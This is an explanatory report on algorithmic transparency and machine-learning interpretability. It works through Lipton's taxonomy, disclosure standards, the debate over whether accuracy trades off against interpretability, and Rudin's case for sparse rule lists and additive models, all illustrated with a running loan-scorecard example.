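# Algorithmic transparency: conflicts among its definitions and whether interpretability can be achieved

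## What it can mean for a model to be transparent

Algorithmic transparency covers any way of making an automated system open to human understanding or scrutiny. Concern about transparency goes back to the 1970s, when lenders began to score consumer credit automatically, and has grown as software has come to help decide who gets a loan, a job or bail. People who ask for transparency want different things. An engineer may want to know how the software computes its result, an applicant why she was rejected, and a regulator what the company tested before using the system.

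*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, supplied much of the vocabulary for telling these requests apart. Lipton found that researchers often called their models "interpretable" without defining the word, and concluded that it covered several distinct ideas. Interpretability is best understood as a loose family of properties that let people understand a model, so calling a model interpretable means little until the speaker says which property they mean.

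### How a model turns inputs into an output

Programmers write most ordinary software as explicit rules. For some tasks, nobody knows the rules well enough to write them down, so developers can use machine learning instead. They write a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a learning algorithm chooses their values from examples. The *Introduction* to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares parameters to knobs. Once training has set the parameters, the program is called a model. The facts given to the model are its input features, and the fact it is meant to predict is the label.

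A lender's scorecard will serve as the running example. It has three input features: yearly income in thousands of dollars, the debt ratio (debts as a percentage of the credit open to the applicant) and the number of late payments on record. The model is

score = 40 + 0.5 × income − 0.6 × debt ratio − 8 × late payments

and the lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. Take an applicant who earns 60 thousand dollars, has a debt ratio of 35 percent and has paid late twice. She starts from 40, gains 30 for income, loses 21 for debt and 16 for the late payments, and ends on 33. The lender refuses her. Strictly speaking, the cut-off at 50 lies outside the model, which outputs only a score. It is a decision rule that the lender chose.

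The numbers 40, 0.5, −0.6 and −8 are the parameters. To find them, the lender would collect records of past borrowers, each with the three features and a label, such as a mark out of 100 for how well the borrower repaid. A loss function measures how far the predictions miss the labels. For numerical labels it is usually the squared error, so a miss of ten points counts a hundred times as much as a miss of one. The learning algorithm looks for the parameters that give the smallest average loss on these records, which are called the training data. The lender then checks the model on test data, which are records held back from training, because a model can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones.

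The scorecard is a linear model, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Each weight is the change in the output when its feature increases by one unit and the others stay the same. An extra thousand dollars of income adds half a point, and one late payment cancels out sixteen thousand dollars of income. The form is easy to state but rigid. Going from no income to 50 thousand dollars adds 25 points, and so does going from 1 million to 1.05 million. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter points out that the first increase probably improves a borrower's chance of repaying far more than the second.

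A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of tests instead of a sum. Each interior node tests one feature, each branch is a possible result, and the leaf at the end of a path holds the prediction. In *Decision trees*, Cafiero (2026) compares this to the game of twenty questions. A tree for loans might first test whether the applicant has paid late more than once. The refused applicant has, so the next node tests whether her income exceeds 80 thousand dollars. It does not, so the path ends at a leaf marked "refuse" without any test of her debt ratio.

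A neural network puts layers of intermediate calculations between the features and the output. Each unit in a hidden layer takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an activation function, most commonly one that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer does the same with those results, and a final weighted sum gives the score. Without the activation function, the network would be equivalent to a linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

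Suppose one hidden unit computes max(0, debt ratio − 0.5 × income). For the refused applicant it outputs 35 − 30 = 5. If she earned 90 thousand dollars, the difference would be −10 and the unit would output 0, so the same debt counts against her through this unit only at the lower income. In a real network, training sets all the weights together and nobody designs the individual units. Even a small network with these three features, one hidden layer of 100 units and one output has 501 parameters, and large networks have billions.

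### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton uses "transparency" for answers to the question "how does the model work?" and "post-hoc explanation" for answers to "what else can the model tell me?" He did not consider the division absolute. Transparency can apply to a whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The scorecard easily meets this definition, since the applicant can check her score of 33 by hand. The 501-parameter network would take her 400 multiplications, which she could do in an afternoon, but a network with billions of parameters is far too large to work through. "Reasonable" is a matter of judgement, though Lipton thought the limits of human cognition left room to argue over only a few orders of magnitude. He also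 noted that a large model can take little effort to use. A decision tree that asks twelve questions on every path has 4,096 leaves, too many to hold in mind, yet anyone can trace a single applicant through it in twelve steps.

Decomposability requires that each input, parameter and calculation have a meaning that a person can grasp. In the scorecard, −8 means that a late payment lowers the score by 8 points. In Lipton's example of a medical decision tree, a node might stand for all patients with diastolic blood pressure above 150. Suppose the lender bought its data from a broker who labelled the columns only V1, V2 and V3. The applicant could still compute her score of 33, so the model would remain simulatable, but nobody could tell her what V3 was or why it had lowered her score by 16 points. A linear model with 5,000 plainly named features is decomposable but not simulatable, because each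 weight makes sense by itself but no one can follow how they produce the total.

Transparency of the training algorithm concerns the learning procedure, whatever the finished model looks like. The test is what people can prove about it: that training will settle on an answer, that there is only one such answer, and that this will hold for data nobody has seen yet. Linear models with squared error pass, and the proof is short. Write X for the table of features, with one row for each past borrower and an extra column of ones for the constant. Write y for the list of labels and w for the list of weights. Training minimises ‖y − Xw‖², the sum of the squared misses. Provided that no column of X is a combination of the others, one can compute the weights ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Linear Regression* chapter shows that for every possible w

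‖y − Xw‖² = ‖y − Xŵ‖² + ‖X(ŵ − w)‖².

The choice of w has no effect on ‖y − Xŵ‖², while ‖X(ŵ − w)‖² is never negative and equals zero only when w = ŵ. So ŵ gives a smaller squared error than any other set of weights, and two lenders with the same records must get the same scorecard.

The proviso about the columns matters because, without it, the data can determine the scores but not the weights. If the lender recorded monthly as well as yearly income, a weight of 0.5 on yearly income and none on monthly income would give every applicant the same score as a weight of 6 on monthly income and none on yearly. Infinitely many mixtures of these two weightings would also give the same scores.

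Lipton had no such proof for neural networks. Their training methods worked well, but nobody could guarantee that they would work on a new problem. He also remarked that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency.

### Explaining a decision after the fact

A post-hoc explanation of a model is produced after the output and need not describe the computation behind it, so a developer can add one to an opaque model without making it less accurate. People explain their own decisions in a similar way. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal without knowing what happened in her brain, and the process that produces her explanation may be separate from the one that produced her decision. An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. Lipton sorted post-hoc explanations into text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example.

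Text explanations put reasons into words. The lender's letter might read, "We refused your application because of two late payments." Without those payments, the applicant would have scored 49 and the lender would still have refused her, so the reason is plausible but doesn't explain the decision. Software can also write text explanations. Lipton described a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chose actions and a second put the strategy into words. The researchers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its sentences could be plausible without describing how the first model chose its actions.

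Visualisation is an attempt to see what a model has learned. One technique plots a network's internal representations in two dimensions, where similar cases tend to lie close together. Another alters an image step by step until chosen units in the network respond more strongly to it. When Mordvintsev and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, dog faces appeared all over the picture, probably because the training data contained many animals.

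Local explanations describe how a model behaves near one case and may not hold for others. For an image, a saliency map marks the pixels where a small change would affect the output most. For a loan, the equivalent is a list of how strongly the score responds to a small change in each feature. In the scorecard, that list is 0.5, −0.6 and −8 for every applicant. In a network, it varies from person to person. The hidden unit described earlier responds to a small raise when the applicant earns $60,000 but not when she earns $90,000.

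Another local method fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs for inputs near the case. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) contrast such local approximations with global ones, which imitate the model over all possible inputs. They describe a trade-off between how simple an approximation is, how accurate it is and how many cases it covers. Many of these methods produce feature attributions, which give each input feature a number for its share in the output, but they calculate the numbers differently.

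Explanation by example points to similar cases, much as doctors cite case studies to support a treatment. The lender could show the applicant the repayment records of the five past borrowers most like her. For a neural network, "most like her" means having the closest outputs from the hidden units, and a loan officer might pick different borrowers.

### Disclosure, and two senses of one phrase

Lipton's scheme leaves out disclosure, which means giving out information about a system, whether or not the recipient can understand the model from it. The lender could publish its formula. It could also keep the formula secret and publish what the scorecard is for, whose records were in the training data, how often it erred on the test data and whether the errors fell more heavily on some groups. A refused applicant who read all this would know a good deal about the system but still could not compute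 her own score. The owner of a large network can release every weight without helping readers understand any single output.

Standards bodies mostly treat transparency this way. Under CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), the European adoption of an international standard, a system is transparent when its stakeholders receive relevant information about it. The standard divides this information into four levels, starting with the broadest: the system's social and environmental context, including labour practices; the system itself, including its intended purposes and limitations; the model and how it was built; and the datasets, including their origins and known biases.

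*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of language models, likewise describes transparency as releasing parameters and documents about the training data and the system, and treats interpretability as a separate quality. Legal writers tend to link the two. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) treats disclosure as valuable partly because it makes explanation, and therefore accountability, possible.

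Lipton used "algorithmic transparency" only for the provable properties of a training procedure. In policy, the phrase has a much broader meaning. The Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* defines it as being open about how algorithmic tools support decisions, and British government departments must publish records of the tools within the standard's scope. A tool can be transparent in either sense without being transparent in the other. For example, a department can be open about a neural network even if nobody can prove anything about its training, and a lender can tell the public nothing about a scorecard that has a unique solution. From here on, this report uses "algorithmic transparency" in the broad sense and calls Lipton's property "transparency of the training algorithm".

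### What people want it for

Lipton also asked why anyone wants interpretability, and found five purposes in the research literature: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Trust has several meanings. If it means only confidence that a model predicts well, good test results can provide it and interpretability adds nothing. A lender who uses a scorecard to make decisions may also care which applicants it gets wrong. If the scorecard errs only where an experienced loan officer would also err, the lender loses nothing by letting it decide. Causality refers to the hope that a model will point to possible causes, as when a regression finds a strong association between smoking and lung cancer. The regression establishes only the association, and scientists still have to test whether smoking causes the cancer.

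Transferability is a model's ability to keep working when conditions differ from those in its training data. According to Lipton, the American company FICO trained its credit models with logistic regression, a close relative of the linear model, and gave interpretability as a reason. Credit models can fail to transfer because borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending as before. If the refused applicant doubled her limit this way, her debt ratio would fall to 17.5 percent and her score would rise from 33 to 43.5, but her ability to repay would not change.

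Informativeness matters when a model advises a person who makes the decision. Lipton compared a prediction given without other information to a supervisor who names one conference and says nothing else when a doctoral student asks where to submit a paper.

The demand for fair and ethical decisions arises because the usual accuracy measures give little assurance that, for instance, a prediction of reoffending does not discriminate by race. People also want to be able to contest decisions. Lipton thought an explanation would help them do so only if it made falsifiable claims and there were a way to change the decision once those claims were shown to be false. The version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that later appeared in *Communications of the ACM* opens with an applicant who has been refused a loan and may want reasons in order to overturn the decision, or just to do better next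 time.

Lipton traced all five purposes to a mismatch between what a model is trained to optimise and what people need from it. Training minimises error, and the standard tests use only the predictions and the true labels. An employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and lawful, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a function for a computer to minimise. If accuracy captured everything people cared about, they would have little reason to ask for an interpretation.

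There are five competing views about which kind of transparency to seek. The first, which starts from Lipton's paper, is that interpretability involves several conflicting demands, so meeting one more fully can mean meeting another less. The second is that important decisions call for models simple enough to read. The third is that one can explain decisions without examining the model's internal workings, and the fourth is that people can take trained networks apart and understand them. The fifth is that disclosure and testing should come before understanding. Advocates of these views disagree about whether a readable model has to be less accurate, whether an explanation that leaves out the actual computation is good enough to act on, and whether a large network has internal parts that a person could understand. They also disagree about whether a refused applicant needs to understand the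 model herself or needs only good evidence that someone has checked it.

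## The view that interpretability is several demands that conflict

Lipton wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* partly to examine researchers' often-repeated claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. He found that this is true for only some meanings of "interpretable". He also argued that the demands people make in the name of interpretability can conflict with one another, and sometimes with the purpose of the model.

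### Linear models and deep networks

Linear models have the advantage in algorithmic transparency, and Lipton did not dispute this. Whether they are also simulatable and decomposable depends on their inputs. Nobody can work through a linear model with many thousands of features in a reasonable time. A model with only a few features may be too rigid to predict well, so analysts usually combine the recorded facts into new inputs by hand, a practice called feature engineering.

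Suppose debt does more harm to low earners than to high earners. A network can learn this with the hidden unit described earlier, max(0, debt ratio − 0.5 × income), but the lender's scorecard cannot express it. An analyst therefore calculates that quantity for every borrower, names it "strain" and adds it to the scorecard with a weight of −0.4. The refused applicant, who earns 60 thousand dollars and has a debt ratio of 35 percent, has a strain of 5. If she earned a thousand dollars more, she would gain 0.5 points through the weight on income and another 0.2 because her strain would fall to 4.5. Someone with the same debt ratio and an income of 90 thousand would gain only 0.5. The weight on income no longer gives the effect of a raise, because her income cannot change without changing her strain. A reader can still work this out with one engineered feature, but when there are several hundred,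 the individual weights mean very little.

In Lipton's work with Kale and Wetzel on clinical records, linear models could approach the performance of recurrent neural networks, which read a patient's measurements in sequence, only by giving up decomposability. Lipton also warned that the weights on plainly named features can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. If those features are missing and frail people get vaccinated more often, vaccination can appear to raise the risk of flu.

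Deep networks usually take raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs mean something. Lipton concluded that choosing between a linear model and a deep one often means choosing between transparency of the training algorithm and decomposability. This overstates the network's decomposability, because his definition also requires every parameter and calculation to have a meaning, and a large network's weights have no obvious one. Neither model is decomposable, since the scorecard's engineered inputs already lack a clear meaning and the network's calculations lack one from the first layer after the input.

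The case for linear models also needs a qualification, which Lipton himself supplied in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, a set of interviews edited by Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues (2023). He pointed out that linear models had always needed a great deal of feature engineering to succeed in complex domains, and that nobody had a satisfying theory of feature engineering. The proof that training reaches a unique solution applies only after the analyst has chosen the features, so two lenders with the same records will get the same scorecard only if their analysts also built the same inputs. A neural network learns its features and weights together, so the step that nobody could explain is now part of the algorithm.

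Andrew Gordon Wilson, another contributor to the interviews, denied that networks are especially mysterious. He argued that researchers had reproduced much of their supposedly strange behaviour in simpler models and had proved informative limits on networks' errors on new data. Lipton thought theory had still not caught up with the deep learning of 2014.

Networks have a clear advantage for some post-hoc explanations. Their hidden layers contain representations that a researcher can plot, put into words or use to find similar cases, while the three-feature scorecard has only its weights. Lipton granted that linear models had the better record in studying the natural world, but he knew of no theoretical reason this had to be so.

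### Following one decision and grasping the whole model

Simulatability also has two measures, the number of steps per decision and the size of the model, and the second grows much faster than the first as a decision tree gets deeper. Adding a yes-or-no question to every path adds one step to each decision but doubles the number of leaves. A tree with 20 questions on every path has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 leaves. A loan officer could trace one applicant through it in a few minutes, but reading every leaf at one per second would take her about twelve days without sleep.

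This is why Lipton held that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The tree's decisions are far easier to trace than those of the 501-parameter network from the previous section, since each takes 20 comparisons rather than 400 multiplications. But the network is easier to read in full, because it has only 501 numbers while the tree has more than a million leaves, although few people would learn much from reading 501 unlabelled weights.

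Which measure matters depends on the question. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local interpretability, knowing the reasons for a specific decision, from global interpretability, knowing what patterns are present in general. The refused applicant needs only her own path through the tree. An auditor checking whether a higher income ever leads to a refusal has to compare paths across the whole tree. The auditor could have a computer search the leaves, but would then be relying on the search rather than on her own reading of the model.

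### Whether people meet the standard

A loan officer, like any person, fails all three of Lipton's tests for transparency, yet people still think she can explain her decisions. Lipton concluded that if humans are interpretable, it is only in the post-hoc sense.

Some critics of interpretability research argue that people cannot really explain themselves, so machines should not have to. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, rejected this argument. He gave the example of conference speakers, who can explain why they submitted their papers and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California. Human explanations may be incomplete or dishonest, but they draw on a broad knowledge of how the world works, and Lipton doubted that people who dismiss them have stopped asking others for reasons. He wrote that a linear model is simple, can perhaps give verbal reasons if someone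 adds a method for producing them, and cannot provide an account of the real-world dynamics its predictions depend on. A person, he wrote, is nearly the opposite on these three counts.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) worried that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. A judge explains a sentence by giving reasons, not by describing the brain processes behind it, and a prejudice the judge is unaware of can affect the sentence without appearing in those reasons. Zerilli and colleagues proposed that algorithmic decisions should also be explained by reasons, and that regulators should not treat a description of an algorithm's inner workings as the ideal.

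In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces that argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Lipton's distinctions complicate the first premise, because its truth depends on which kind of transparency is meant. A loan officer and a large network both fail Lipton's three tests of transparency, but the officer can answer follow-up questions from her knowledge of lending, while software that writes explanations for the network may only be imitating how people talk about loans.

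The second premise is open to doubt even if the first is true. If brains and software are both opaque, people might reasonably want more from both. Engineers can also redesign software, unlike a brain. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed, killing 189 people, after a sensor malfunctioned and the plane's stability software, which relied heavily on that one sensor, pushed the nose down. A pilot might have given a reason like "The plane seemed to be climbing too steeply", but to prevent the next crash, engineers needed to know that the design depended on a single sensor.

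Zerilli and colleagues accept that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible without much sacrifice, so the dispute is mainly about what to do when transparency requires a large one. Researchers covered in The Psychologist argued that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people may harm society. The magazine's writer cautioned that this argument depends on clear evidence that the algorithms are more accurate.

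### When transparency costs performance

Lipton thought that some arguments against opaque models would rule out any model able to match or surpass people at complex tasks. The definition of simulatability shows why, since it requires that a person be able to follow every calculation, which limits how much calculating the model can do. Someone who completes a multiplication every ten seconds gets through 2,880 in an eight-hour day, so a model that needs a million would take her 347 working days. Requiring every model to be simulatable would therefore rule out good predictions wherever they need that much arithmetic.

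A simulatable model may still beat people, because a formula is much easier to check than to discover. A loan officer can confirm the score of 33 in a minute, though she could never have worked out the scorecard's weights in her head from ten thousand repayment records. How often simple models predict as well as complex ones is an empirical question.

Lipton gave the example of medicine, where developers might use transparent models to win doctors' trust but slow the improvement of care because those models predict less well. He wanted developers to make sure that the desire for transparency was justified and not just a concession to institutional prejudice against new methods. *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets out the case for putting accuracy first. Doctors already accept treatments they cannot explain, and the physician Eric Topol gives the example of electroconvulsive therapy for severe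 depression. In a citizens' jury study, participants were less likely to value interpretability over accuracy in health care than in other settings.

Kyunghyun Cho made a related comparison to drug trials in the interviews that Goldblum and colleagues collected. Randomised trials can show that a drug works for a given group of patients even if nobody knows how it works. Cho added that knowing the mechanism helps researchers judge which other patients the drug would help, a benefit close to what Lipton called transferability.

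A model that is more accurate on test data can also lead to worse care, because its benefit depends on whether doctors follow it. Suppose doctors alone are right in 75 cases out of 100, an opaque model in 90 and a readable one in 85. If doctors always follow the readable model but follow the opaque one only a random half of the time, patients get 85 correct decisions with the readable model and 82.5 with the opaque one. A hospital would have to measure how doctors use each model to know which is better for patients.

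### Who receives an explanation and who gains from it

Post-hoc explanations avoid the loss of accuracy, but Lipton thought they could mislead, especially when developers optimise them to satisfy an audience. If a developer trains software to write the explanations that readers rate most highly, the training rewards whatever readers like, whether or not it matches the model's computation, so the explanations can mislead even if nobody intends to deceive. Lipton saw the same pattern in hiring and college admissions, where praise for "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and he did not want machines to repeat it on a larger scale. In 2023 he gave the problem an economic cause, which is that sellers use interpretability methods to placate customers who feel uneasy, usually with good reason, about trusting a model.

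The philosopher John Zerilli observes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that research on explaining opaque models has had to put ease of understanding ahead of completeness and realism. As a result, people can often understand an explanation that doesn't faithfully describe the model's computation. Zerilli argues that this approach is broadly right, though others have treated it as a shortcoming of the field.

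To judge such an explanation, it helps to know what it is for. Weller (2017), in *Challenges for Transparency*, listed eight purposes:

1. A developer wants to see how a system works in order to debug or improve it.
2. A user wants a sense of what the system does and why, so as to predict its behaviour in new circumstances.
3. Society wants to understand the technology's strengths and limits and overcome a reasonable fear of the unknown.
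4. A user wants to know why the system made one particular decision, in order to check or challenge it.
5. An expert, such as a regulator, wants to audit a decision in detail, for instance after a self-driving car has crashed.
6. Those responsible for safety want to monitor the system and test it against standards.
7. The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system into use, wants users to feel comfortable so that they keep using it.
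8. The deployer wants to lead users into some action, such as buying a product.

Weller distinguished the audience of an explanation, who receives it, from its beneficiary, who gains from it. He thought the first six purposes were broadly good for society, provided the explanations are faithful. When the aim is to reassure or steer users, the user is the audience but the deployer is the beneficiary. Such a deployer may not need to give a real reason. Weller cited a 1978 experiment in which people asking to jump a photocopier queue succeeded 60 percent of the time with no reason, 93 percent with the empty reason that they had to make copies, and 94 percent with a real one.

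A deployer can still manipulate people with faithful explanations by choosing among several true ones. The refused applicant is 17 points short on the original scorecard. The lender could truthfully tell her that she would qualify if she earned 94 thousand dollars, or that she would qualify if she cut her debt ratio to 6 percent. If the lender also sells a debt-reduction service, it has a motive to give her only the second explanation. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*, Klenk (2023) calls the worry that transparency can serve manipulation apt, but criticises earlier papers' basis for raising it.

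The purposes can also conflict when everyone is honest. A regulator's audit may require a complete record of each step, but that record would overwhelm an applicant who wants to know what to contest. Weller noted that a more faithful explanation may take more time and effort to understand.

### Definitions, tests and the case for dropping the word

Lipton proposed that anyone who calls a model interpretable should choose a definition and show that the model meets it. For transparency, they can show this directly by counting the calculations, stating what each part means or giving the proof about training. For a post-hoc explanation, they have to name an objective and provide evidence that the explanation achieves it. In 2017 he complained that researchers sometimes offered only an appealing picture as evidence. Six years later he still found that papers invoked trust, fairness or causality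 and then presented methods with little connection to any of them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim base their definition on people instead of on properties of the model. They call a system interpretable if it can give people an account they understand, and they would test claims of interpretability by experiment. In the most demanding tests, real users do their real work, such as doctors diagnosing patients with and without the explanation. Less demanding tests give ordinary people a simplified task. The least demanding involve no people and measure a proxy, such as the depth of a decision tree. This makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the proxy tracks human understanding.

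Two of the simplified tasks are especially useful. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to produce a different one. People who read the letter attributing the applicant's rejection to her two late payments would probably predict that the lender would have approved her without them. That prediction is wrong, so the letter fails the test even if it sounds reasonable. In a third task, people only choose the better of two explanations, and they might well choose the letter.

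These tests could also show whether Lipton was right that interpretability is several things. Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with real tasks as rows, methods as columns and people's measured performance in the cells. Statistical analysis could then show how many factors account for the results. If one factor explained nearly all of them, Lipton's separate notions would matter less in practice. Filling in the table would be expensive, because every cell needs its own experiment. The table also wouldn't measure the transparency of the training algorithm, which consists of mathematical facts that hold whether or not any user understands them.

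The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a more radical conclusion from the same confusion. According to the summary in *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021), she argued that the concept is unclear and that people want interpretability mainly as a means to other ends, such as fairness, so they should pursue those ends by whatever methods work. She also separated causes from justifications. Someone who asks a person for reasons for an answer does not want to hear which neurons fired, and a trace of a network's internal activity may be just as unhelpful. Krishnan did not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) also proposes to put explainability "in its place" and turn to justifiability instead.

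Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, reply that Krishnan's argument is hasty. Interpretability may have value in itself, and even if it does not, it may be an all-purpose means, like money, which people want without knowing everything they will spend it on. The comparison is persuasive where the ends are hard to list in advance. Doshi-Velez and Kim think the need for explanation arises in such cases, where nobody can write down every way in which a system might fail or discriminate, a problem they call incompleteness. A lender can compare its model's error rates for men and women without looking inside the model, so for that purpose Krishnan is right. But the lender cannot test for a form of unfairness that nobody has thought of, and someone who reads the model might notice one.

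In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon, Lipton and colleagues (2023) try to say what the various demands should have in common. They list seven definitions of transparency, from disclosing data collection to explaining how a system works, and find the word too overloaded to express precise policy aims. Their ideal is information that a user can understand, that bears on the behaviour the user observes, and that is honest, which includes being as comprehensive as necessary. They acknowledge that more complex systems are harder to explain in terms users can follow.

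### Conflicts of logic and conflicts of practice

Two demands conflict logically if no model could meet both. Lipton's three kinds of transparency do not conflict in this way, because the original scorecard meets all three: anyone can work through it, each part has a meaning, and its training has a unique solution. The conflicts appear when the model must also reach a certain accuracy on a certain task. If a linear model is accurate enough only with heavily engineered features, the lender must give up decomposability to keep its proof that training has a unique solution. This conflict is practical, and it would end if an analyst found a few meaningful features that predicted just as well.

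The two forms of simulatability are also compatible. If a model uses each part at most once per decision, as those described here do, anyone with time to work through the whole model also has time to work through one case. Someone with time to work through one case may not have time for the whole model, as the 20-question tree shows. Transparency and post-hoc explanation are independent, since the loan officer can give reasons without being transparent and the scorecard is transparent without giving reasons.

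Simulatability and high performance are logically incompatible only on tasks where every sufficiently accurate model needs more steps than a person can follow. Nobody can identify these tasks from the definitions alone, and the failure of one simple model does not show that a better simple model is impossible.

Whether an explanation can both satisfy its audience and be truthful depends on the case. A lender with a sound scorecard can give one that does both. If a lender's model penalises applicants for their race, a faithful explanation will not reassure them, and the lender will have to change the model before it can honestly do so.

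## The view that models should be simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would rather courts, hospitals and lenders used models simple enough to need no separate explanation when someone's freedom, health or money is at stake. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. People often explain a black box by training a second, simpler model to imitate its outputs, but Rudin thinks such explanations can be misleading.

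### Why an imitation must be wrong somewhere

Suppose a lender makes decisions with a large neural network and explains them with a short list of rules. If the rules matched the network's decision for every possible applicant, the lender could use the rules alone, so the lender needs the network only if the rules sometimes disagree with it. Rules that match the network 90 percent of the time misstate its decision for one applicant in ten, and Rudin thinks nobody should trust either model on that basis.

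An imitation can also match a model's outputs but give the wrong reasons for them. Rudin's example is a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether police will arrest someone again. Both features are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so an imitation that used race could make nearly the same predictions. It would attribute them to race, which was not an input to the original model.

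Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and claimed that COMPAS depended on race after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that COMPAS does not seem to be linear, and that it may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

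The argument is sound for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but it does not cover true statements about a single decision. If the lender tells the refused applicant that she would have qualified with an income of $94,000, that statement is exactly true of the original scorecard, though it is incomplete and she could not reconstruct the scorecard from it.

Rudin also has practical objections to black boxes. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge has to consider it separately, but a judge who cannot see the model may not know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries per person. If clerks get 1 percent of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with 3 percent for a form with three entries.

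### Short rule lists and scorecards

Rudin gives no general definition of interpretability, because what people can read depends on the field. For tabular data, she usually wants models to be sparse, with few terms, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A short rule list with plainly named inputs is both simulatable and decomposable. Some of the larger models Rudin accepts are decomposable but too big for anyone to take in whole. This section therefore uses "readable" to mean at least decomposable.

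Rudin's main example is a rule list that predicts whether police will arrest someone within two years:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, this list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions. This suggests that secrecy added no accuracy, but it does not test a complex model. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could read it if its owner published it. For evidence on complex models, Rudin points to other studies in which standard machine learning methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable ones.

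A program called CORELS found the list by minimising

(1/n) × (number of the n training cases that the list gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules).

The penalty λ is the largest increase in error rate that the analyst will accept to remove one rule. Suppose a list of three rules misclassifies 330 of 1,000 cases and a list of six misclassifies 310. With λ = 0.01, the error rate plus the penalty for all the rules is 0.33 + 0.03 = 0.36 for the shorter list and 0.31 + 0.06 = 0.37 for the longer one, so the shorter list wins. With λ = 0.005, the totals are 0.345 and 0.34, so the longer list wins.

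Older programs add one condition at a time, taking whichever helps most at that point, and can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS is guaranteed to find the list with the lowest possible total on the training data. Checking every list would take too long, so it uses theorems to rule out large groups of them. For example, if the opening rules of a list already make enough mistakes to push its total above the best one found so far, CORELS discards every list that begins with those rules. It took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

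Another program, RiskSLIM, builds scorecards in a similar way, allowing only whole-number weights from −10 to 10 and adding a penalty for each feature used. Rounding the weights of an ordinary model is quicker but tends to make it less accurate. If the lender rounded its weights of 0.5 for income and −0.6 for debt to 1 and −1, it would double the effect of income but increase the effect of debt by only two-thirds.

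Rudin accepts some models that are too long to read in full, provided each refusal has a short reason. For example, a lender could refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "more than one late payment and an income below 80 thousand dollars". If an applicant meets that condition, it fully justifies her refusal without her seeing the others. But she cannot tell from it how to get a loan, because after a raise she might still meet another condition.

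### Additive models and the asthma rule

A generalised additive model replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve:

score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ).

Here β₀ is a constant, x₁ to xₚ are the input features, and each f is a function of a single feature, so an analyst can plot it. When the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, another function turns the sum into a probability. In the loan scorecard, the income curve could rise by half a point per thousand dollars of income up to $80,000 and then stay flat. The refused applicant would still score 33, but a raise could bring her to 43 at most, so she would have to reduce her debt ratio or have fewer late payments to qualify.

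The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a widely used version. It builds the curves from small decision trees, cycling through the features many times and adjusting each curve slightly to reduce the remaining error. It can also add terms for pairs of features, which an analyst can plot as a coloured grid. A term for income and debt could express the "strain" described earlier, where debt does more harm to low earners. An EBM is decomposable, and a patient person can look up and add the terms for one case, but nobody can keep dozens of curves and grids in mind at once.

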